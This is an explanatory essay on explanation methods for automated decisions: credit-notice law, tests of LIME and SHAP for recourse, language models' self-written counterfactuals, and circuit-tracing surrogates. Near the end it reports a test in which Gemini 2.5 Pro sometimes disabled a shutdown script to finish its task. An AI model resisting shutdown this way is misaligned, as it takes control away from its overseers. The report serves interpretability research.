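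In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw explanations with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. This group had less confidence in the model but was not significantly less willing to deploy it. GAM users read the plots more accurately than SHAP users.

Everyone in both studies used a tool, so the results do not show whether the tools helped or hurt. But they show that a developer's objective should measure the faults people find, because participants' confidence was unreliable.

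### Legal requirements

Laws on automated decisions also contain explanation objectives, but rarely precise ones. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote contrast recourse, which concerns future decisions, with contestability, which concerns past ones. Contestability gives a refused person information they can use to demand that the decision-maker review or revoke the decision. The information should show a serious possibility of error, but it does not have to prove one.

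In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to give the specific principal reasons, with the refusal or on request, even if its model is hard to explain. But the official commentary on the rule does not require the lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice can list "income" without a target of 48.

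The commentary also allows more than one way to choose the reasons. A lender may list the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those who only just passed. Suppose the average applicant earns 40, owes 8 and is 40 years old, while those who just pass earn 44, owe 8 and are 30 on average. By the first method, the loan applicant's main reason is age, where she is 0.6 points behind. By the second, it is income, where she is 0.7 points behind, and age is not on the list. These notices help with understanding, and with contesting if they reveal an improper factor or an error in the records, but they give little help with recourse.

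In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union summarised its data protection ruling of 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. According to the judgment, which BAILII publishes, the information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good.

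The Court held that the General Data Protection Regulation gives people in her position a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. It said the main purpose of this right is to let them express their point of view and contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

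That describes a counterfactual, but the Court did not specify which data to change. Telling the loan applicant that she needed an income of 48 might satisfy the ruling while giving her no grounds to object to the use of age. Huang and Grote argue that we cannot expect one counterfactual to help people both contest a decision and act to change it, because the features that matter for contesting, such as race, tend to be ones people cannot change.

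Contesting a decision may also take several counterfactuals. A hiring model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if she were a white woman or a Black man, but accept her if she were a white man. With five yes-or-no traits, there are 31 combinations of changes to check.

Some errors are easier to find by checking the data than by reading a counterfactual. Huang and Grote describe a mortgage applicant whom a bank refuses because it recorded her debt-to-income ratio wrongly. A counterfactual reveals the mistake only if it mentions that ratio, whereas showing her the record would reveal it directly. The Court treats checking one's data as a separate right of access, so a European applicant can ask for both.

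Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide, explains that the duty falls on the deployer, the organisation that used the system to make the decision, not on the company that built it. Leaseurope, a federation of the leasing industry, notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Unlike the right in the Austrian case, Article 86 is not limited to fully automated decisions. The explanation is meant primarily to help people understand the decision and can also help them contest it, but it does not have to include advice on what to change.

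*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed several parts of the Act. Under the amended *Article 113*, the Act applies in general from 2 August 2026, and Article 86 was not postponed. But the rules that classify systems such as credit scoring as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 depends on that classification, so it is doubtful that a refused borrower can rely on it before then.

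### Who sets the objective

People may not know what they need from an explanation until they have seen one. Liao and colleagues found that needs varied with the person's role and expertise, the type of data, the stakes and the stage of use, and they doubt that anyone can define all these needs in advance. Huang and Grote compare the problem to that of a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows everything about their habits but not which one matters.

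This is a good argument against fixing one objective for everyone, but an objective can still be stated for each question. If the loan applicant first asks about income and then about age, each question has its own neighbourhood and test. Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model, with help from case workers who know the law and the system.

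Needs can also conflict. An outsider could use enough answered queries to reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. Explanations can also help people game a model, and Huang and Grote expect this to benefit those who are already privileged. Designers told Liao and colleagues that doctors resented explanations that interrupted their work.

Stating the objectives separately shows what each party would lose in such conflicts, though it does not remove them. When a dispute involves trade secrets or other people's data, the Court of Justice requires the company to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. The Court does not allow national laws that normally deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

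A harder problem is that a deployer may choose the objective that suits it. Huang and Grote call this "explanation hacking", a term they take from Sullivan and Kasirzadeh. A bank that wants to avoid complaints about age can offer only counterfactuals about income, all of them valid. An American lender could compare its two lists of reasons and send the one that omits age. Requiring the bank to publish its objective would reveal such a choice without making it fair. A regulator could also fix the comparison group in advance and require lenders to test every protected trait, whether or not an applicant asks.

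## Testing LIME and SHAP when the objective is recourse

American lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, and they commonly choose them by ranking features with SHAP or LIME and listing the top few. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2025) tested these lists for recourse by checking, for each listed feature, whether the person could win approval by changing it. They call a failure of this test "reasons without recourse". For one refused borrower, SHAP's top four features were all either impossible to change, like age, or would not have led to approval if changed. The borrower could have won approval by changing either income or the feature for having more than one line of credit, neither of which was in the top four.

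The loan applicant has the same problem. Suppose she can raise her income by up to 10 and pay off up to 10 of debt, in whole thousands, and her age is fixed. LIME ranked her features in the order income, age, debt, and KernelSHAP in the order age, income, debt, so with either method a notice giving two reasons would name income and age. But debt, which both methods ranked last, is the only feature she can change on its own to get the loan. Paying off 9 is enough, whereas raising her income by 10 leaves her score at −0.4.

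### The responsiveness score

Let $R_j(x)$ be the cases a person can reach by changing feature $j$, including any side effects on other features but excluding the starting case. The responsiveness score is the share of these cases that get the desired prediction:

$$\mu_j(x)=\frac{1}{|R_j(x)|}\sum_{x'\in R_j(x)}\mathbb 1\bigl[f(x')=\text{approve}\bigr]$$

Cheon and colleagues illustrate it with a 24-year-old who has three loans and no guarantor:

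| Change | Decision |
|---|---|
| Reduce the loans to two | Approve |
| Reduce the loans to one | Refuse |
| Reduce the loans to none | Approve |
| Find a guarantor | Approve |

Loans score 2/3. A guarantor scores 1 because the only possible change works, though finding a guarantor may still be hard. Age has no permitted changes, so its score is set at 0. For the loan applicant, 2 of the 10 possible reductions in debt work, so debt scores 0.2, while income and age score 0.

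When the features are discrete, a program can compute the score exactly by listing every case in $R_j(x)$, much as Kothari and colleagues listed whole reachable sets. These lists are much shorter because only one feature changes at a time, apart from side effects.

For continuous features, the program draws random changes within the feature's own limits, uses a solver to discard any that break a linked rule, and continues until it has enough. Cheon and colleagues used 500 draws per feature. If 1% of the permitted changes work, the chance that all 500 draws fail is about 0.7%. A sampled score of zero is therefore good evidence that few changes work, but it does not prove that none do.

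If every feature scores zero, either the prediction is fixed or the person has to change at least two features. Suppose the loan applicant has savings of only 8. No single change gets her the loan, so all her scores are zero, but she would get it by paying off 8 and earning 2 more.

The reachable set for a feature is a neighbourhood chosen to fit the objective. The score is the simplest possible surrogate fitted there, a constant. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the constant with the smallest squared error is the share of approvals. By default, LIME instead samples inputs from across the training data, so its coefficient for income depends partly on incomes that the applicant cannot reach.

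### Results on three lending datasets

Cheon and colleagues trained logistic regression, random forest and XGBoost models on the HELOC, German credit and Give Me Some Credit datasets. They sorted the features into bands or yes-or-no columns. Their rules included only limits meant to apply to everyone. For each refused person, they listed up to four features, the number the US consumer finance regulator recommends for a notice.

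On HELOC with logistic regression, 92.7% of LIME's lists and 77.3% of SHAP's contained no responsive feature, meaning none with a score above zero. These figures need a denominator. Out of every 1,000 people refused:

- 410 could win approval by changing one feature
- 368 could do so only by changing two or more
- 222 had fixed predictions

Even a perfect method would therefore have failed for 590 of the 1,000 people. Among the other 410, whom such a list could have helped, LIME named a responsive feature for 73 (about 18%) and SHAP for 227 (about 55%).

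LIME's 18% is about what chance would produce. The 410 people had an average of 2.3 responsive features out of 43, counting no more than four per person. Four features picked at random would include at least one responsive feature roughly 20% of the time. SHAP did much better but still missed nearly half of these people.

The next table shows the results of the same adjustment for every model. The third column gives the share of refused people who could succeed by changing one feature. The other columns give the share of *those* people whose list named at least one such feature. In the last two columns, the lists leave out features that nobody can change under the rules.

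| Dataset | Model | One feature is enough | LIME | SHAP | LIME, actionable only | SHAP, actionable only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | Logistic regression | 41.0% | 18% | 55% | 57% | 72% |
| HELOC | XGBoost | 25.3% | 27% | 70% | 79% | 81% |
| HELOC | Random forest | 31.7% | 43% | 69% | 72% | 74% |
| German credit | Logistic regression | 74.2% | 11% | 0% | 55% | 47% |
| German credit | XGBoost | 68.2% | 0% | 1% | 43% | 48% |
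| German credit | Random forest | 48.0% | 0% | 23% | 49% | 74% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Logistic regression | 72.4% | 48% | 73% | 61% | 92% |
| Give Me Some Credit | XGBoost | 76.0% | 77% | 75% | 90% | 91% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Random forest | 93.2% | 47% | 79% | 77% | 85% |

Leaving out unchangeable features helped in every case, often a great deal. Lenders that already use these methods could easily make this change, but on German credit it still missed about half of the people in most cases. It also doesn't help people with fixed predictions, who still get a list of four features that they could work on without changing the outcome.

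The German credit results depend heavily on the rules about which features can change. These rules allow changes to only 9 of the 36 features and treat the loan's size and duration as fixed, although an applicant can often ask for a smaller loan. If SHAP listed the loan amount, the test counted this as a failure even if a smaller loan would have been approved. The printed rules for Give Me Some Credit are also odd, because they let a person's debt ratio rise to 1 or more but never fall back below 1.

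The share of fixed predictions also differs between models, even models of the same type. On HELOC, this XGBoost model gave fixed predictions to 53.1% of the people it refused, compared with 22.3% for the XGBoost model that Kothari and colleagues audited.

### When the name of a feature is not enough

A responsive feature can still mislead someone who does not know how far or in which direction to change it. Cheon and colleagues examined this using an XGBoost model trained on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, with continuous features left as numbers. The model rejected 23,459 people.

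One applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The model would approve them if they cut this to below 50.4%, or to between 65.1% and 67.7%, so a cut to 66% would work but a larger cut to 55% would not. Another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, could get approved by changing their income alone only if they earned at least 581 less. Monthly income appeared in 48.1% of SHAP's explanations and was responsive in 20.6% of those.

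Cheon and colleagues then looked for features that were responsive, kept working beyond some threshold, and had to change in the direction most people would expect. Fewer than 7% of the lists from SHAP and LIME contained even one such feature. A counterfactual with a target value would show the second applicant what the model requires, but advice to earn less is more a sign of a fault in the model than a sensible plan.

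### Is the test fair?

Every list built from responsiveness scores consisted entirely of responsive features because the method lists only features with scores above zero, so this result is not evidence that the method is better. LIME and SHAP were also at a disadvantage on this measure because they always listed four features, so a person with fewer than four responsive features could never get a list that was entirely responsive.

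The findings about LIME and SHAP do not depend on the new score, however, because anyone with access to the model can change a listed feature and see whether the decision changes. The findings show that attributions are a poor guide to recourse, but not that they are incorrect. The impossibility theorem implies that a SHAP value need not reveal what a change near the case would do.

Cheon and colleagues did not compare their score with a counterfactual search that changes one feature at a time. Such a search would be a stronger baseline, because it would find a responsive feature for everyone who has one and would also give a target value. Their score has the advantage of suiting notices that name features without amounts, since it is the probability that a random permitted change to the feature will work. But people do not choose changes at random, and the study did not test what they do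 after reading a list of features.

The test also ignores combinations of features. If the applicant with savings of 8 received a list naming income and debt, she could get the loan by changing both, but the test would count each as unresponsive. Some of the lists given to the 368 people who needed to change several features may have been useful in this way.

An explanation passes the test in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) if some combination of changes to the features it cites would reverse the decision. For example, US public housing rules bar a family because its assets are too high and, separately, because it owns a suitable home. An explanation that cites only the assets is correct, but if the family reduces them and reapplies, it will be refused again. To pass, an explanation must cite at least one changeable feature from every separate reason for the refusal. In six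 of the seven rule systems studied, for at least 95% of refusals with several reasons, no single correct reason was enough to pass. A list of every changeable feature would always pass, so the test makes sense only with a limit on length, such as the four reasons in a credit notice.

Responsiveness scores cannot simply replace the current lists. On HELOC with logistic regression, 59% of refused people would get no list. Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding explanations from people with fixed predictions and alerting developers or regulators, but American law requires reasons for those refusals too. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that the official commentary also forbids lenders to leave out a principal reason. Lenders would therefore have to give advice on recourse alongside the principal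 reasons, including any the applicant cannot change.

### Easy changes, hard changes and joint changes

The score gives every permitted change equal weight, so it depends on how wide the permitted range is. If the loan applicant could raise her income by up to 20, 3 of the 20 possible raises would work, for a score of 0.15. If the rules allowed raises of up to 100, the score would be 0.83, although her prospects would be no better. In the test with continuous features, the stated limits for monthly income were 0 and about 3 million. If the program spread 500 draws evenly over that range, an average of fewer than one would fall below 4,100.

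Cheon and colleagues propose a version that accounts for difficulty by adding up the costs of all the changes that work for each feature and listing the features with the lowest totals. As printed, the formula puts a feature first if no change to it works, because its total is zero, and it counts each additional change that works against a feature. For the loan applicant, with cost measured in typical spreads, income gets 0 and debt gets 2.25 + 2.5 = 4.75, so the formula ranks income first. Using the lowest cost among the changes that work, instead of the total, would avoid both faults. For debt this is 2.25, the distance to the nearest counterfactual that changes only debt.

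They also propose a "robust" score, the lowest score a feature could have if the person's other features shifted slightly. If the applicant's income might fall by up to 2 while she pays off debt, only the full reduction of 10 is sure to work, so the score for debt falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

In *Responsiveness Verification*, Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025) let an action change several features rather than one. An action $a$ is followed by a random side effect $\varepsilon$, so the new case is $x+a+\varepsilon$. Responsiveness becomes the probability that this case gets the desired prediction. For the loan applicant with limits of 10 and 10 and no side effects, it is 47/121, or about 0.39. The method estimates this probability by sampling, and 299 draws without a success are enough to reject the hypothesis that at least 1% of actions work, at the 5% significance level. By default it still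 gives all permitted actions equal weight, so that a test also covers actions nobody thought likely.

An auditor can use the same method to find which rules matter most. With limits of 5 on her raise and 6 on her debt repayment, the applicant's responsiveness is zero. Raising the first limit to 10 increases it to 0.12, while raising the second to 10 increases it to 0.27, so the limit on repaying debt is the greater obstacle. When people disagree about the rules, the auditor can compute responsiveness under each version and check whether the conclusion changes.

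### Joining attributions and counterfactuals

An attribution can also use a counterfactual as its point of comparison. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure by Wells Fargo researchers that uses Shapley values to divide up the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile. The reference can be the nearest point on the decision boundary, although the bank's example uses a profile well inside the approved region. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a reference near the boundary suits credit notices better, because it shows where the applicant fell short of the standard for approval.

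For the loan applicant, the nearest case within her reach has an income of 40 and a debt of 6. With that case as the reference, her attributions are −0.5 for income, −0.4 for debt and 0 for age. They add up to −0.9, her whole shortfall, and only the features she has to change have non-zero values. How useful the result is depends on the reference case. If the search isn't limited to what she can change and returns a case that differs from hers only in having an age of 45, age gets the entire −0.9.

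Even with a good reference, Shapley values can understate how much an applicant would gain by changing one of several features that act together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit utilisation add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when both are present. A past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving 2 to each feature, so a notice with two reasons lists the delinquency and the inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the utilisation would remove the full 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the utilisation figure was a mistake, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

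Testing one feature at a time would solve that case but fail in another. Suppose a penalty applies if *either* of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so a one-at-a-time test assigns no credit to either factor, whereas Shapley values assign half to each. To avoid relying on either ranking for advice, a lender can state the attributions as its reasons and add a separate counterfactual that changes as many features as necessary and is checked against the model.

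## Counterfactuals and surrogates for language models

A credit model's inputs are numbers, so a program can measure a change by adding up the differences in each feature. It is much less clear what counts as a small change to the text that a language model takes.

### Changing a text

Suppose a language model labels this film review negative: "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience." Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, give two edited versions that it would label positive. One ends "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". The other ends "engaging, enjoyable, and managed to engage the audience". They measure how close an edited text $x'$ is to the original $x$ by

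$$\text{closeness}(x,x')=1-\frac{\text{edits}(x,x')}{\max(|x|,|x'|)}$$

where the edits are insertions, deletions and replacements. Counted in words, the first version needs 7 edits and has a closeness of 0.36, while the second needs 3 and has a closeness of 0.73.

The number of edits doesn't measure how much a text's meaning changes. Adding "not" to "I would recommend it" reverses its meaning with one edit, while a paraphrase can replace every word without changing the meaning. Kalyvas and colleagues therefore also compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that another network computes to represent a text's meaning. But some counterfactuals have to change the meaning, so high similarity is not always desirable.

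The edited text also has to be fluent. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 20 quadrillion ways to replace three words of an 11-word sentence. Nearly all of them are gibberish, and a model's response to gibberish is a poor guide to how it treats real writing. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes two common solutions. One swaps key words, such as "terrible" for "great", and tests each result on the model. The other uses a second language model to write the candidate edits.

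Researchers can also ask a language model to write a counterfactual for its own answer. The model answers, then edits the input so that its answer would change. To test whether the counterfactual is valid, the researchers submit the edited input in a new conversation, where the earlier answer cannot influence the model.

### Valid or minimal, but rarely both

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a language model that would approve the loan applicant at any income of 48 or more. She asks what would have changed the decision. If the model replies "an income of 200", the answer is valid but far from minimal. If it replies "45", the change is small, but the model would refuse her again. The applicant needs a valid answer because she will act on it, but an auditor trying to locate the threshold would learn more from the invalid answer, since 45 is much closer to 48.

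Measuring minimality requires knowing the nearest valid counterfactual, which is impractical to find among all possible texts. Mayne and colleagues avoided this problem by turning small tables into text. They described people by age and education, houses by area and numbers of rooms and floors, and patients by age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. Each dataset contained every combination of its listed values, which came to between 1,600 and 1,936 combinations. The researchers collected the model's answer for each one, so they could look up the nearest combination with a different answer.

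They tested seven models: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. One prompt asked for any counterfactual, and the other asked for the smallest change and explained how to measure distance. The table shows averages over the seven models. "Overshoot" is how much farther the valid counterfactuals were from the original than the nearest valid one, on a scale where 1 is the greatest distance possible in the dataset.

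| Question | Prompt | Valid | Exactly minimal | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000? | Any change | 97% | 9% | 0.13 |
| Income above $50,000? | Smallest change | 36% | 18% | 0.02 |
| House price above $1.5 million? | Any change | 96% | 0.04% | 0.36 |
| House price above $1.5 million? | Smallest change | 20% | 12% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease? | Any change | 98% | 0.1% | 0.36 |
| Heart disease? | Smallest change | 27% | 14% | 0.02 |

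When the models could make any change, they often made an extreme one. Asked to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, o3 gave the largest house allowed 46% of the time. When the models had to make the smallest change, they usually changed too little to alter the prediction. The low overshoot in those rows is less impressive than it looks, because it excludes invalid counterfactuals, and small edits tend to work only for cases that start near the boundary.

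Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause. Difficulty with the distance formula cannot explain the strongest models' failures. o3 was right every time when picking the closest of four houses, yet it found the smallest valid change for only 24% of houses. Inconsistent answers were not the main cause either, at least for Llama 3.3 70B on the income question, where 91.4% of its invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings.

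A more likely cause is that the models do not predict their own answers. The larger DeepSeek-R1 model never tried to do so in 30 samples of its written reasoning, and often referred to the decision boundary of some other model. Telling it to predict its own answers raised validity on the house question only from 21.4% to 23.3%. All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better.

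The bank could submit the application with different incomes, each in a new conversation, instead of relying on the model's own explanation. If a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal, seven queries would be enough to find the threshold among whole-number incomes from 31 to 100.

### Self-generated counterfactuals for ordinary text

High validity is not guaranteed even when the model may make any change. An earlier study of several model families, *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025), found that models sometimes struggled to produce counterfactuals, and that their predictions often disagreed with the counterfactuals they did produce.

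Kalyvas and colleagues tested ten models from the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models edited film reviews to reverse the sentiment, and edited short passages to change whether a given statement followed from them. The table shows the share of counterfactuals that were valid with the basic prompt.

| Task | Llama, 1B | Llama, 70B | Qwen, 1.5B | Qwen, 72B |
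|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 3% | 82% | 17% | 94% |
| Passages and statements | 22% | 87% | 53% | 94% |

The large models usually succeeded with this prompt even though it called for minimal changes, unlike the models in the study by Mayne and colleagues. This may be because reviews contain words that plainly express an opinion, and replacing enough of them moves the text well past the boundary. A description of a house has no comparable words to mark the $1.5 million threshold. Mayne and colleagues also found no clear link between a model's general ability and its performance, but their smallest model had 27 billion parameters, and most of the improvement in the later study was among models smaller than that.

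Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close the edited text was to the original, which is not the same as minimality. In one setting, the smallest Llama model's edited reviews had an average closeness of 0.83, but only 3.5% were valid. A model that returned the text unchanged would get a perfect closeness score but never produce a valid counterfactual.

In that setting, the model had to list the words behind its answer before editing them. Across the ten models, this step usually produced closer edits and more overlap with the words that human annotators had marked as evidence. In Kalyvas and colleagues' figures, validity averaged 63% with this step and 62% with the basic prompt, although they write that the step made the counterfactuals less faithful, by which they mean less often valid.

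They are right to warn that an explanation can look more human without being more faithful. Overlap with the annotators' choices shows that the model edited the words a person would have edited, but it doesn't show that those words determined the model's answer. For example, the newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting", which no annotator would have marked as evidence of atheism.

### The local replacement model

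A counterfactual shows which edit changes a model's output, but not how the model computes that output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a surrogate for the internal computation, built at Anthropic for two language models, an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

These models contain two main kinds of component. Attention layers move information between words, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each word. The surrogate keeps the attention layers and replaces the MLPs with a *cross-layer transcoder*, a network trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs while keeping most of its units inactive. Its reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

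$$\hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{k=1}^{\ell}W^{k\to\ell}a^{k}$$

where $a^k$ holds the activations of the units at layer $k$ and $W^{k\to\ell}$ holds learned weights. Ameisen and colleagues call the units "features", but they are internal parts of the surrogate, not inputs like income. Researchers can often label a unit by looking at the texts that activate it, whereas an original neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts.

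The result is called a *replacement model*. For the 18-layer model, the best version predicted the same next word as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The test prompts were ones that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

To match the original model more closely, the researchers build a *local* replacement model for each prompt. They fix the attention patterns (which determine where each word draws information from) and the scaling factors at their values in the original model. They also add an error term at each layer and word, equal to the true MLP output minus the transcoder's reconstruction. If an MLP outputs 5.0 and the transcoder gives 4.2, the error term is 0.8.

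With these corrections, the local replacement model's output on that prompt exactly matches the original's. But the error terms are constants. If a change inside the network would raise the true MLP output to 6.0 and the reconstruction only to 4.5, the replacement model still adds the same error term of 0.8 and gives 5.3.

The exact match is guaranteed, so it is not evidence that the surrogate works the same way as the original. Ameisen and colleagues instead measure how much of the computation passes through the labelled units. They draw a graph of how the prompt's words, the active units and the error terms contribute to one another and to the output. *Completeness* is the share of the nodes' inputs that does not come from error terms, with nodes weighted by their influence on the output. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's words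 without reaching an error term. If a path has three steps and 20% of the input at each step comes from error terms, completeness is 0.8 but the replacement score is 0.8³ ≈ 0.51.

In one example from the 18-layer model, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents an open software library for training these transcoders, reports scores of about 0.95 and 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

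A more demanding test is to make the same internal change in the surrogate and the original and compare the effects. In the 18-layer model, the effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). The differences grew considerably over later layers.

### How it differs from LIME

The local replacement model is a local surrogate in the sense that it stands in for a complex model at one input. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and departs from it elsewhere. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies a similar method to Gemma-3-4b-it and also freezes the units' own nonlinearities, which makes the surrogate linear around the input.

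Otherwise it has little in common with LIME:

| | LIME | Local replacement model |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Inputs and outputs | The network's internals |
| What it imitates | The output | The MLP outputs at every layer |
| How it becomes local | A new fit to weighted samples around the case | Frozen values and error terms added to a transcoder trained on varied text |
| Match at the case itself | Approximate | Exact |
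| Result | Weights on inputs | A graph of internal steps, often with hundreds of nodes after pruning |

The local replacement model has no sampled neighbourhood, so its construction doesn't determine how far from the prompt it should remain accurate. Researchers have to choose which internal changes to test, much as a user of LIME has to choose which inputs count as near.

Freezing attention can also remove the part that needs explaining. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt", and the model continued with "Sally". The graph traces this back to the earlier "Sally" but does not show why the model used that word.

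Even so, researchers can use the graph to form hypotheses and test them on the original network. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) used a version with a separate transcoder for each layer to study Qwen-3 models. One prompt was "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". In the 14-billion-parameter model, the graph showed units for "accountant" already active before the model produced "an". Turning off such units made "an" less likely in cases the models got right. Making the units five times as active in cases the models got wrong made "an" much more likely, including in the 4B and 8B models. Neither change had much effect when the right word was "a".

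### Defined tasks and open exploration

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team studies how neural networks work internally. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team recommends testing methods by measuring progress on a "proxy task", a defined task that gives objective feedback and stands in for a larger goal. One example is predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour, which amounts to testing counterfactuals.

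The team bases this argument on its own work on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into units much as transcoders do. For much of 2024, it judged the autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed the activations with few active units. It now considers this a mistake, because nobody knew what a lower but non-zero error meant for any practical use. The team learned more by testing them on tasks. For example, it had expected classifiers built on these units to perform better on unfamiliar data, but this was largely false. Similarly, a completeness score of 0.80 does not show whether the missing part matters to the user's question.

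The team also recommends trying simple methods first. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions were confusing it. They changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, and the model then always complied. The researchers answered their question with this counterfactual edit to the prompt, without using a surrogate.

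The choice of task can also make results misleading. The team warns that a lie detector could pass a test by catching only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and still miss real deception.

The case for exploration is that researchers often cannot name the right task in advance. A commenter on the DeepMind post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks, partly because this makes it much easier to work out what is going on. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) also responds to the post, drawing on the history of Venetian glassmaking.

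DeepMind's team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries, and thinks part of the field should pursue it. But it thinks too many researchers already do, and suggests exploring for a limited period, often about two weeks, before looking for a task that can confirm the findings. It acknowledges that Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic has done unusually well with a looser approach, following its curiosity and using tasks mainly as a final check. The post supports its advice with selected projects, not a controlled comparison, so it is weak evidence about which approach leads to more discoveries.

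The disagreement is mostly about when to introduce a task. DeepMind's team counts a simple prediction as a task, such as predicting the effect of a particular intervention. Hanna and Ameisen's experiment meets that standard. Their graph suggested that the "accountant" units influenced the choice of "an", and the researchers tested this by changing those units in the original network.
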